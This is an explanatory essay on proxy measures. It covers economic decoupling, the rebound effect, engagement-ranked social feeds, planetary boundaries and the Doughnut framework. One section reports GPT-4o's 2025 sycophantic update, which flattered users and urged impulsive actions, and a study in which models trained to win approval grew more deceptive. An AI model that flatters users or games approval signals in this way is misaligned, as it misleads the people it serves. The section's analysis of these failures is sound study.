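Post-growth researchers, who argue that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, mostly accept that absolute decoupling happens but object that it is too slow. In a 2023 study of 36 high-income countries, Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found that 11 had achieved absolute decoupling of consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions from GDP between 2013 and 2019. At the rates they achieved, those 11 countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%, equivalent to a steady decline of about 1.4% a year. By then they would have emitted 27 times their fair share of what the world can still emit while keeping warming within 1.5°C.

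The results are compatible, because a country that grows by 2% and cuts emissions by 0.5% counts as a success in the British report and as a failure for Vogel and Hickel. Vogel and Hickel's figure of 27 also depends on a value judgement, since they divided the remaining emissions equally among the world's people. A more generous allowance for rich countries would reduce the overshoot but not change the observed rate of decline, which is well short of 6.7% a year on either side's figures.

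The UN High-Level Expert Group similarly says, in its one sentence on the subject, that growth and carbon emissions have decoupled in parts of the world, but not at the speed or scale needed to avert severe consequences.

The disagreement is over what past rates of decline imply about the future. Advocates of green growth argue that most of the record comes from years when solar panels and batteries were expensive and few governments charged much for carbon emissions, so a slow decline under weak policy is not evidence of a limit on what strong policy could do. They add that growth helps to pay for replacing power stations and heating systems, and that voters whose incomes are stagnating may turn against climate policy.

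Post-growth researchers argue that a plan should not depend on a rate of decoupling that no large economy has sustained. They propose that rich countries cut unnecessary production and share work and income more evenly, so that people's needs are met with less energy. They usually exempt poor countries, where the link between GDP and welfare is strongest. This proposal is also untested, since no rich democracy has deliberately held its output down for decades while keeping employment and public services intact.

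Carbon is also a relatively favourable case, because a grid can replace coal with wind and supply the same electricity. Nobody has found a comparable substitute for land. Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that relative decoupling was frequent for materials and emissions, but long-term absolute decoupling was rare. They concluded that observed rates of decoupling could not deliver large, rapid cuts in resource use and emissions. The global record since then gives little reason to revise this conclusion. Kate Raworth's Doughnut framework compares human needs with ecological limits, and by its measures overshoot of those limits grew between 2000 and 2022 while world GDP more than doubled.

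The evidence therefore supports neither the claim that growth always increases emissions nor the claim that present trends will reduce them fast enough. A country that cut its emissions by 6.7% a year for a decade while its economy grew would be stronger evidence than another count of countries whose emissions have fallen slightly.

### The rebound effect

Efficiency is one of the main routes to decoupling, but increased use tends to offset part of the saving. When a car needs less petrol per kilometre, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving lost in this way.

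Suppose a household uses 100 litres of petrol a month and buys a car that needs 20% less per kilometre. If it drove the same distance, it would use 80 litres and save 20. With a rebound of 30%, it loses 6 of those 20 litres to extra driving:

saving = 20% × (1 − 0.30) = 14%.

The household uses 86 litres and drives 7.5% further than before. At a rebound of 100%, it would save no fuel. At 120%, it would use 104 litres, more than it did with the old car, and drive 30% further. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this last case in 1865, arguing that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

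Few households respond to a more efficient car by driving 30% further, because most people have only so many places to go. But they may spend the money they save on petrol on a flight, and if enough drivers need less petrol, its price falls and other people buy more. Cheaper energy can also help energy-intensive industries expand. Measuring all of these effects is much harder than checking a household's mileage. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2021 and concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. At a rebound of 50%, a country that wants to use 20% less energy needs efficiency improvements that would save 40% without rebound.

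A country's measured emissions already include the extra driving and flights that follow efficiency gains, so observed decoupling rates need no further correction for this rebound. Forecasts can overstate the saving, however, if they use an engineer's estimate and assume that people won't change their behaviour.

Governments can also counteract rebound by taxing fuel. The more efficient car cuts the cost of driving a kilometre by 20%, and a tax that raises the price of petrol by 25% returns that cost to its old level, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The household has no new reason to drive further, although the government still has to spend the tax revenue on something. If the car runs on electricity from wind or solar power, extra driving adds little to emissions, but it still wears out tyres and adds to traffic.

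## Engagement as a stand-in for what people want

GDP values goods at the prices people pay for them, which makes sense if people buy what they want. Social media companies similarly rank posts by engagement, assuming that people click on, share and reply to what they want to see. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour revealed preferences, while stated preferences are what people say they want. The two often agree, but someone who stays up until two in the morning arguing with strangers online reveals a preference for arguing that they may well reject the next day.

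### How a feed ranks posts

Most major platforms use the same basic method, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who analysed Twitter's code in 2023 (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute). Twitter, now X, published a much fuller version of the code in August 2026, including the numbers it uses to rank posts.

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model predicts how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, report it and so on. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty such predictions. The software multiplies each prediction p by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

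score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

It then adjusts the scores, for example to stop one author from filling the feed, and sorts the posts. About 35 of them appear on the screen. Whatever the person does next becomes data for later predictions.

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article on the release, lists the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for reporting a post. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not counts, so some people were wrong to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer than likes and would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

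Suppose a birdwatcher's friend posts photographs of a warbler, and a politician posts an insult aimed at people like the birdwatcher. If asked which post they would rather see, the birdwatcher would choose the warbler. The table uses X's weights and invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Warbler: chance | Warbler: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.01 |
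| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 0% | 0 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.40 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.1% | −0.04 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.02% | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.22 | | 0.32 |

The insult ranks first because the birdwatcher is quite likely to reply angrily, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75, but that only lowers the insult's score to 0.24, which is still the highest.

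If the birdwatcher replies, the model has new evidence that this person replies to insults. If its predicted chance of a reply to the next insult rises from 8% to 12%, that post will score 0.52 before the discount. The birdwatcher can counter this by pressing "Not interested" instead of replying.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If replies had a weight below about 3.6, the warbler would come first even without the discount for strangers. Narayanan notes that platforms change their weights often, so X's August figures show how such a system works but may not describe the feed for long.

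### Impulse and considered preference

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company could produce a bad feed even if it cared only about making users happy and not about advertising revenue. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

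Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and they count the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each post, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. After each post there is also a probability q that the considered self still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, knowing how the impulsive self will behave.

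Suppose each wanted post is worth v, and whatever else the user could do in that time is worth 1. Working through the model gives a session of 1/(1 − q) wanted posts on average, plus p/(1 − p) unwanted ones, and a net benefit of

(v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p).

The table shows four versions of a feed when v is 1.5.

| Feed | Posts wanted | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
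| Original (q = 90%, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting (q = 93%, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More compulsive (q = 90%, p = 80%) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Very compulsive (q = 90%, p = 90%) | 10 | 9 | 19, if opened | −4 |

A company that measures only session length cannot distinguish the second feed from the third. Both lengthen sessions from 10 posts to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. If the company keeps making the feed more compulsive, session length keeps rising until the user expects to end up worse off and stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

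Return visits are a somewhat better measure, because in the model the considered self decides whether to return. But they are still a coarse measure. The user in the example keeps returning to the third feed, since a benefit of 1 is better than nothing, so the company gets no warning until the benefit is gone.

In this model, longer sessions mean happier users when the impulsive self is not involved, just as a host who automatically refills the salad bowl does no harm. Platforms need other evidence, such as a small amount of survey data, to tell whether their posts appeal to the impulsive self.

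### Did Twitter users want what they saw?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

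People who enjoy anger may follow angry accounts. The comparison with followed accounts controls for this, so any extra anger in the ranked timeline must come from the ranking. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological timelines in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 standard deviations a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological |
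|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence of whether engagement tracks what people want. Readers liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked timeline made people spend longer on the platform. For political content, then, the ranking appears to have increased engagement while giving users less of what they said they wanted, which is a proxy failure by their own standards. However,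 Twitter measured the extra time across the whole timeline, so it may not have come from political tweets.

The sample was younger than Twitter users overall and more Democratic (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). The audit was also a snapshot, so it could not measure whether writers had already learned to post angrier tweets because those spread further, which would have affected both timelines.

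### Replies and values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined whether the feed reflects what people care about. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a survey based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which range from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same values.

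The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, but a post was more likely to reach the "For You" feed if it clashed with the user's values than if it agreed with them. In their own article on the work, republished by Stuff, the researchers add that X's ranking was most likely to promote posts about tradition, rules and safety, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

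They traced the mismatch to replies. People liked and reposted plenty of posts, mainly ones they agreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often wrote them to object. Because the ranking gave replies far more weight than likes, it learned most from posts that users objected to, as with the birdwatcher and the insult.

The effect was stronger for Democrats, for whom the content that the ranking amplified was more than four times as misaligned as it was for Republicans. That ratio does not show the absolute size of either mismatch. The researchers attribute the gap to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. Epstein was more cautious in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), saying that X might also carry more right-wing content to begin with. The study was observational, so it cannot separate these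 explanations as an experiment could.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the problem had been real and that X had fixed it. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of rage bait, and said that in July 2026 the company had given them a "15x boost" when the post came from a friend. He said this cut rage bait by an order of magnitude, but he is the only source for that figure. The boost is also fourfold rather than 15x, because JOPR found that the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, for original posts by people who follow each other.

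If the birdwatcher and the friend follow each other, even a fourfold increase raises the warbler post's score to 0.37 and puts it first. But the formula still does not distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one, so an infuriating post from a cousin would also gain from the boost.

### What the political experiments can show

Many people worry more about whether feeds change their users than about whether feeds please them. In the largest early test of this, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the switch changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

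However, the Meta participants had already been using a ranked feed, so the experiment tested only the effect of switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching it on as well as off. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% the chronological one.

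The table shows the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
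| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00* | 0.00* |
| Low well-being | +0.03* | +0.01* |

Switching the ranked feed on raised the share of people who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching it off changed none of these views. The test of switching it off had about three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain the lack of effect.

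Gauthier and colleagues propose a mechanism for the asymmetry. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear when a user returns to the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has already followed accounts because of it, so switching it off removes little of its influence.

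This explanation fits the Meta result, but it isn't the only one that does. The people who had chosen a chronological feed before the experiment may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they read. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020. The safest conclusion from the Meta experiment is that three months without ranking does not undo whatever effects ranking had already had. The experiment could not show that there were no such effects.

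Neither experiment could measure how ranking affects what people post, because the participants were too small a share of each platform's users to change writers' incentives. Other work suggests that the choice of posts matters even within a ranked feed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2025 that moving hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days shifted their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

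A change in political opinion is not itself proxy failure. A user who becomes more conservative may be content with both the feed and the opinion, and a critic who objects is applying a different standard from the user's. The rows on engagement and well-being are more relevant, because they show that switching on the ranked feed made people use X more without measurably changing their well-being.

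### What engagement gets right

These results still leave a reasonable case for using engagement as a measure of what people want. Milli's participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall. Epstein's participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, so the problem on X came from giving heavy weight to replies, which were an exception, rather than from using behavioural evidence in general. A platform could correct this by giving replies less weight or by training a model to recognise hostile ones.

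Behavioural data is also plentiful, and it covers things that people cannot put into words. Few people could have told a survey that they would enjoy videos of strangers restoring rusty tools. Surveys reach a small fraction of users and posts, and people tend to give answers that make them look good. Someone who says they want documentaries but watches comedies every night may want comedies. Kleinberg and colleagues rule this out by assumption when they define the considered self's preferences as the real ones, though they acknowledge that not every appeal to impulse is harmful.

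In a 2024 paper reviewing what platforms had learned about ranking, Tom Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back. They also found that platforms could retain even more users by adding other signals, such as ratings of quality and answers to surveys about individual posts. This counts against both the claim that engagement is the best available guide to what people want and the claim that companies must sacrifice profits to do better.

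Nor is a chronological feed a neutral alternative. It favours whoever posts most often, which is hardly what users mean by wanting control.

### Asking people instead

The simplest alternative is to rank by stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the resulting timelines contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile.

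Much of the improvement came from removing disagreement. The timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The preferences people stated were partly a wish not to hear from their opponents.

This may be less of a problem with a larger pool of tweets. Twitter had selected about half of the twenty for engagement, so few may have been both civil and from the other side. The researchers also tried a variant that used hostility to break ties between tweets that a reader rated equally. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more of their own side.

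A platform could also ask users about their values once instead of asking about every post. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users put a weight on each value they wanted in their feed. Their system scores each post on those values and combines the scores with the user's weights. If the birdwatcher gives nature a weight of 3 and power a weight of 0, a post about a warbler gains 3 points and a post that only asserts dominance gains none. The system adds up weighted scores as X does, but the user sets the weights and the system doesn't have to predict replies.

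In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could use these controls to build feeds that reflected their values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. It is less clear whether many people would use the controls, since Cunningham and colleagues found that few users use the ones platforms already provide. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces a public test of the idea called MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that users can inspect and change.

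Value-based feeds could narrow what people see, as Milli's simulated timeline did. Epstein told 404 Media that he found the prospect of value echo chambers frightening, although he suspects many people would choose diversity if asked. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a possible compromise, promoting posts that appeal to values shared across political divides. But a platform that does this for users who did not ask for it is pursuing its own goal rather than deferring to their stated or revealed preferences.

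People would also try to game any of these measures once posts competed on it. If a score for "caring" determined who got an audience, people selling things would quickly learn to sound caring.

### Approval as a target for language models

Chatbot developers face the same choice of signals. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the model had aimed to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

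OpenAI's explanation involves a weighted sum much like the one used to rank a feed. Reinforcement learning trains a model on a combination of reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT answers. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

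OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The model had done well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive figures. It later said that it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

This case complicates the advice to ask people what they want, because their answer can depend on when they are asked. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, closer to a survey answer than to a click. But people give it seconds after reading the response, before they have acted on the advice or shown the business plan to a bank. A reader may sincerely approve of a flattering response and change their mind a week later.

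In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when language models compete for approval. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, which chose the versions they preferred. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions, and used other software to check the messages for deception and similar faults. The table gives their main results as relative changes.

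| Task | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Winning elections | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Attracting attention | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, promotion of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

The largest figure is a relative increase, and a rare fault can nearly triple and still be rare. The audiences were also language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. Still, the models being trained were told to stay truthful, and training on the audiences' choices made them less likely to do so because the audiences tended to favour small distortions.

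Whether this is proxy failure depends on what the person using the model cares about, as in the invented case of Mark's recommendation system. A charity that wants accurate appeals but trains a model to win donations would be worse off by its own standards, even as donations rose. If its rivals train their models the same way, it may not be able to stop without losing donors to them.

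## How Earth-system limits are set and measured

Limits on environmental damage can be based partly on physical evidence, because the way the atmosphere traps heat, unlike people's approval of an answer, does not change with opinion. Setting the limits still involves a judgement about risk.

The best-known attempt to set such limits for the whole planet is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and 27 other scientists introduced in 2009. They chose nine processes that help keep the Earth system stable, including the climate, the ozone layer and the cycling of nutrients. Their reference point is the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago and is the only state of the planet known for certain to have supported a civilisation. Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity’s future on Earth* that average temperatures during the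 Holocene stayed within about half a degree of 14°C, and that farming and cities began in those conditions.

### From a process to a number

To set a boundary, scientists choose a process and a control variable, the quantity they measure to track it. They then estimate the range of values over which the risk of disrupting the process rises. They place the boundary at the cautious end of this range and a "high-risk line" at the other end.

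The width of the range depends on how much scientists know. Suppose engineers think a bridge might fail at any load from 40 to 60 tonnes. A cautious council would post a limit of 40 tonnes. If better tests narrowed the range to 48–52 tonnes, the council could raise the limit to 48, even though the bridge had not changed.

The climate boundary has two control variables. The first is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was 280 parts per million (ppm) before the industrial revolution. The boundary is 350 ppm and the high-risk line is 450 ppm. The concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987 (Thompson, 2026, *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*). It is now 426 ppm, about three-quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line.

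The second control variable is radiative forcing, the extra energy that human activity traps, measured in watts per square metre. It also covers other greenhouse gases, such as methane. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), an online guide to the latest assessment, puts it at 3.1, against a boundary of 1 and a high-risk line of 1.5. Radiative forcing is about twice the high-risk line, while the first control variable is still in the zone of increasing risk.

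Crossing a boundary makes disaster more likely, but not certain. Katherine Richardson, who led the framework's 2023 update, compares it to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack. Researchers can also revise the thresholds in light of new evidence. In 2015 they lowered the high-risk threshold for carbon dioxide from 550 ppm to 450 ppm because they had learned more about the dangers of high concentrations.

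### Measuring life and synthetic chemicals

The living world, which the framework calls biosphere integrity, is much harder to represent with a control variable. In 2009 the scientists used only the extinction rate. About one species in a million would die out naturally each year. The boundary is 10 per million a year, and the high-risk line is 100.

The extinction rate does not measure what surviving organisms do, such as how much carbon they capture. In 2015 the researchers provisionally added the Biodiversity Intactness Index, an estimate of how much original wildlife remains. But the index relied on experts' judgements about past abundance, which nobody could supply for many ecosystems, and it was a poor guide to how far people had disturbed the Earth system. In 2023 they replaced it with the share of the planet's plant growth that people appropriate, for example by harvesting crops.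 The boundary is 10% and the high-risk line is 20%. The UN expert group still included biodiversity intactness among its 31 indicators, which is reasonable if the aim is to track wildlife rather than the carbon cycle.

For "novel entities", such as plastics and synthetic pesticides, there is no Holocene level to compare with because none of them existed. Scientists set the boundary at zero release of inadequately tested synthetic chemicals. Any such release crosses the boundary, so they can tell it has been crossed without measuring by how much. An article published by the European Geosciences Union (EGU) questions the need for a planetary boundary here when a goal such as "zero single-use plastic" is clear and achievable. That is a fair question for policy. The boundary for novel entities is already closer to a rule about testing than to an estimate of what the planet can absorb.

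### The 2026 assessment

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) assesses all nine boundaries every year. Its *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), to which more than 60 scientists contributed, finds that humanity has crossed seven of them and that pressure on all seven is at a record level. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four of the seven in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities. The other three, land use, freshwater and ocean acidification, are in the zone of increasing risk.

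Humanity has stayed within only two of the boundaries, those for the ozone layer and for aerosols (fine particles in the air). Conditions have improved on both over the past decade, although the ozone layer's recovery has slowed.

The table compares the 2023 update with the 2026 readings in Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026). It leaves out novel entities, which have no reading. For forest, aragonite and ozone, lower numbers are worse.

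| Control variable | Boundary in 2023 | High-risk line in 2023 | 2023 reading | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 350 | 450 | 417 | 426 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.91 | 3.1 |
| Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | Over 100 | 100 |
| Plant growth that people appropriate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Nitrogen fixed (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 190 | 165 |
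| Phosphorus in fertiliser (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 17.5 | 18.2 |
| Original forest area remaining | 75% | 54% | 60% | 64% |
| Land with disturbed river flows | 10.2% | 50% | 18.2% | 22.6% |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture | 11.1% | 50% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 2.75 | 2.41 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| Aerosol difference between hemispheres | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.06 |
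| Ozone (Dobson units) | 275.5 | 261 | 284.6 | 286 |

Several readings for crossed boundaries, including those for plant growth, nitrogen and forest, look better than they did in 2023, which seems to contradict PIK's finding of record pressure. One explanation, given in Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), is that each edition uses its own definitions, so a reading can change because the science has changed. The last two columns therefore don't reliably show a trend.

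Ocean acidification, the boundary PIK most recently listed as crossed, shows how much it can matter where a boundary is set. Corals and many shellfish build with aragonite, a mineral that becomes harder to form as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide and its aragonite saturation falls. The 2026 saturation reading of 2.85 would have been on the safe side of the 2023 boundary of 2.75.

The 2023 boundary for ocean acidification was 80% of the pre-industrial level, then estimated at 3.44. If scientists have kept the 80% rule, a reading of 2.85 crosses the boundary only if their estimate of the pre-industrial level is now above about 3.56. The ocean is still becoming more acidic, and a revised pre-industrial estimate may well be more accurate. But the rise from six crossed boundaries to seven is partly due to a change in where the boundary is set.

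### The Doughnut

Many people could still go hungry in a world that stayed within all nine planetary boundaries. In 2012 Kate Raworth, an economist now at the University of Oxford, added a social minimum to the framework and drew the result as a doughnut. The inner ring is a "social foundation" of needs such as food, schooling and a political voice, and the outer ring is an "ecological ceiling" formed by the planetary boundaries. The aim is for everyone to live in the space between the two.

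Fanning and Raworth (2025), in *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, tracked this with 35 indicators, 22 social and 13 ecological, for as much of the period from 2000 to 2022 as the data allowed. They measure social shortfall as the percentage of people below a minimum standard. For the ecological indicators, they calculate

overshoot = (current value − baseline) / (boundary − baseline) − 1.

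The carbon dioxide concentration was 416 ppm in 2021–22, compared with a pre-industrial level of 280 ppm and a boundary of 350 ppm. People had therefore raised it by 136 ppm, 94% more than the 70 ppm rise the boundary allows.

Global GDP more than doubled over the period. The median social shortfall fell from 47% to 35% of the world's people, while the median ecological overshoot rose from 75% to 96%. The share of people without electricity fell from 21% to 8%, and the share without internet access from 93% to 37%. But food insecurity rose from 23% in 2015 to 29%, and the share of people living under autocratic governments from 46% to 71%.

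Progress on the social indicators would have to be about five times as fast to meet everyone's needs by 2030. Returning within the ecological ceiling by 2050 would require reversing the damage nearly twice as fast as it has been growing. Fanning and Raworth acknowledge that this may be physically impossible for carbon dioxide and extinctions, because the Earth system responds slowly.

They also divided countries into three income groups, using data from 2017. Their six environmental measures are consumption-based, like the emissions figures in the decoupling studies. Except for the population figures, the table's values are medians across the indicators.

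| | Poorest 40% of countries | Middle 40% | Richest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 42% | 43% | 15% |
| Share of global overshoot | 4% | 52% | 44% |
| Share of global social shortfall | 63% | 33% | 2% |
| Overshoot of an equal share per person | 1% | 96% | 273% |
| People below the social minimum | 60% | 29% | 6.6% |

Fanning and Raworth conclude that countries should overcome their dependence on GDP growth. Their figures support this better for rich countries than for poor ones, because rich countries do the most damage per person and have the least deprivation left to remove. Fanning and Raworth accept that priorities must differ between countries. They also accept that the Doughnut does not directly link its two rings, so it cannot show how much fertiliser or energy it would take to end a particular shortfall.

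Some of the social indicators are crude because they apply a single threshold to a country's whole population. One counts everyone in a country with at least five homicides per 100,000 people as below the minimum. As a result, 32% of people in the richest group fall short, mainly because this includes the entire US population. Another sets the threshold at a national child mortality rate of 25 per 1,000 births. If a country of a billion people cut its rate from 26 to 24, the global shortfall on that indicator would drop by about 12 percentage points, for two fewer deaths per 1,000 births.

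### What the control variables leave out

Planetary boundaries are also proxies. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (PBScience, 2025), the previous edition from the same PIK laboratory, uses only one or two control variables to represent each process, so a poorly chosen variable can make a damaged system look safe.

Until 2023 the freshwater boundary was a limit on the total volume of water people consumed from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The world used about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, well below the boundary of 4,000. But a global total cannot show whether one river has run dry while another floods, and it leaves out the soil moisture that crops and forests depend on. Researchers switched to measuring the share of land where river flows or soil moisture have moved outside their pre-industrial range, and found that humanity had crossed the boundary by that measure.

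Something similar happened with phosphorus, which washes off fields and feeds algae that use up the oxygen in water. The 2009 boundary limited the amount reaching the sea to 11 million tonnes a year, and the actual amount was 8.5 million. Critics pointed out that lakes and rivers would suffer serious damage long before the ocean ran short of oxygen. A 2015 revision of the framework added a limit on phosphorus in fertiliser, and the world was using more than twice that amount.

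The aerosol boundary still has this weakness. Its control variable is the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres, because an imbalance can shift tropical rains. The difference is 0.06, within the boundary of 0.1. But the haze level in South Asia is 0.32 on the same scale, and PIK warns that progress in the global figure can hide regions where the air remains outside the safe range. Polluting the cleaner southern hemisphere would also improve the global figure, which would be an unlikely case of the causal Goodhart described earlier for test scores.

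A single global number is still useful for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Delhi has the same effect as a tonne emitted in Oslo. The case for a single global number is much weaker for water.

### Boundaries without thresholds

Critics have often attacked the framework for assuming that every process has a global tipping point. In a 2012 report, the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argued that the framework had "serious scientific flaws", according to Discover. In 2017 the ecologist José Montoya and colleagues objected that there was no evidence for a level of biodiversity below which ecosystems stop working. They also feared that a limit would encourage people to think any damage short of it was harmless.

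In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), Rockström, Richardson and Will Steffen replied that they had never claimed biodiversity has a global tipping point, and that they assume most of the nine processes lack one. Where a threshold probably exists, as with melting ice, they place the boundary short of it. They also wrote, contrary to Montoya, that individual ecosystems can shift abruptly from one state to another. They dismissed the fear that boundaries encourage complacency, noting that the world had stayed within the ozone boundary after returning to it.

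The reply describes the original papers' claims correctly, but publicity for the framework encourages the misreading. For example, Globaïa tells visitors to its dashboard that the framework identifies "thresholds" beyond which irreversible damage becomes increasingly likely.

The reply also makes some of the numbers harder to defend. The two lines for extinctions are ten and a hundred times the natural rate, which looks more like a judgement about orders of magnitude than a measurement. If harm rises gradually with the extinction rate, with no sudden change at any point, the physical evidence does not favour a boundary of ten times the natural rate over one of five or twenty times.

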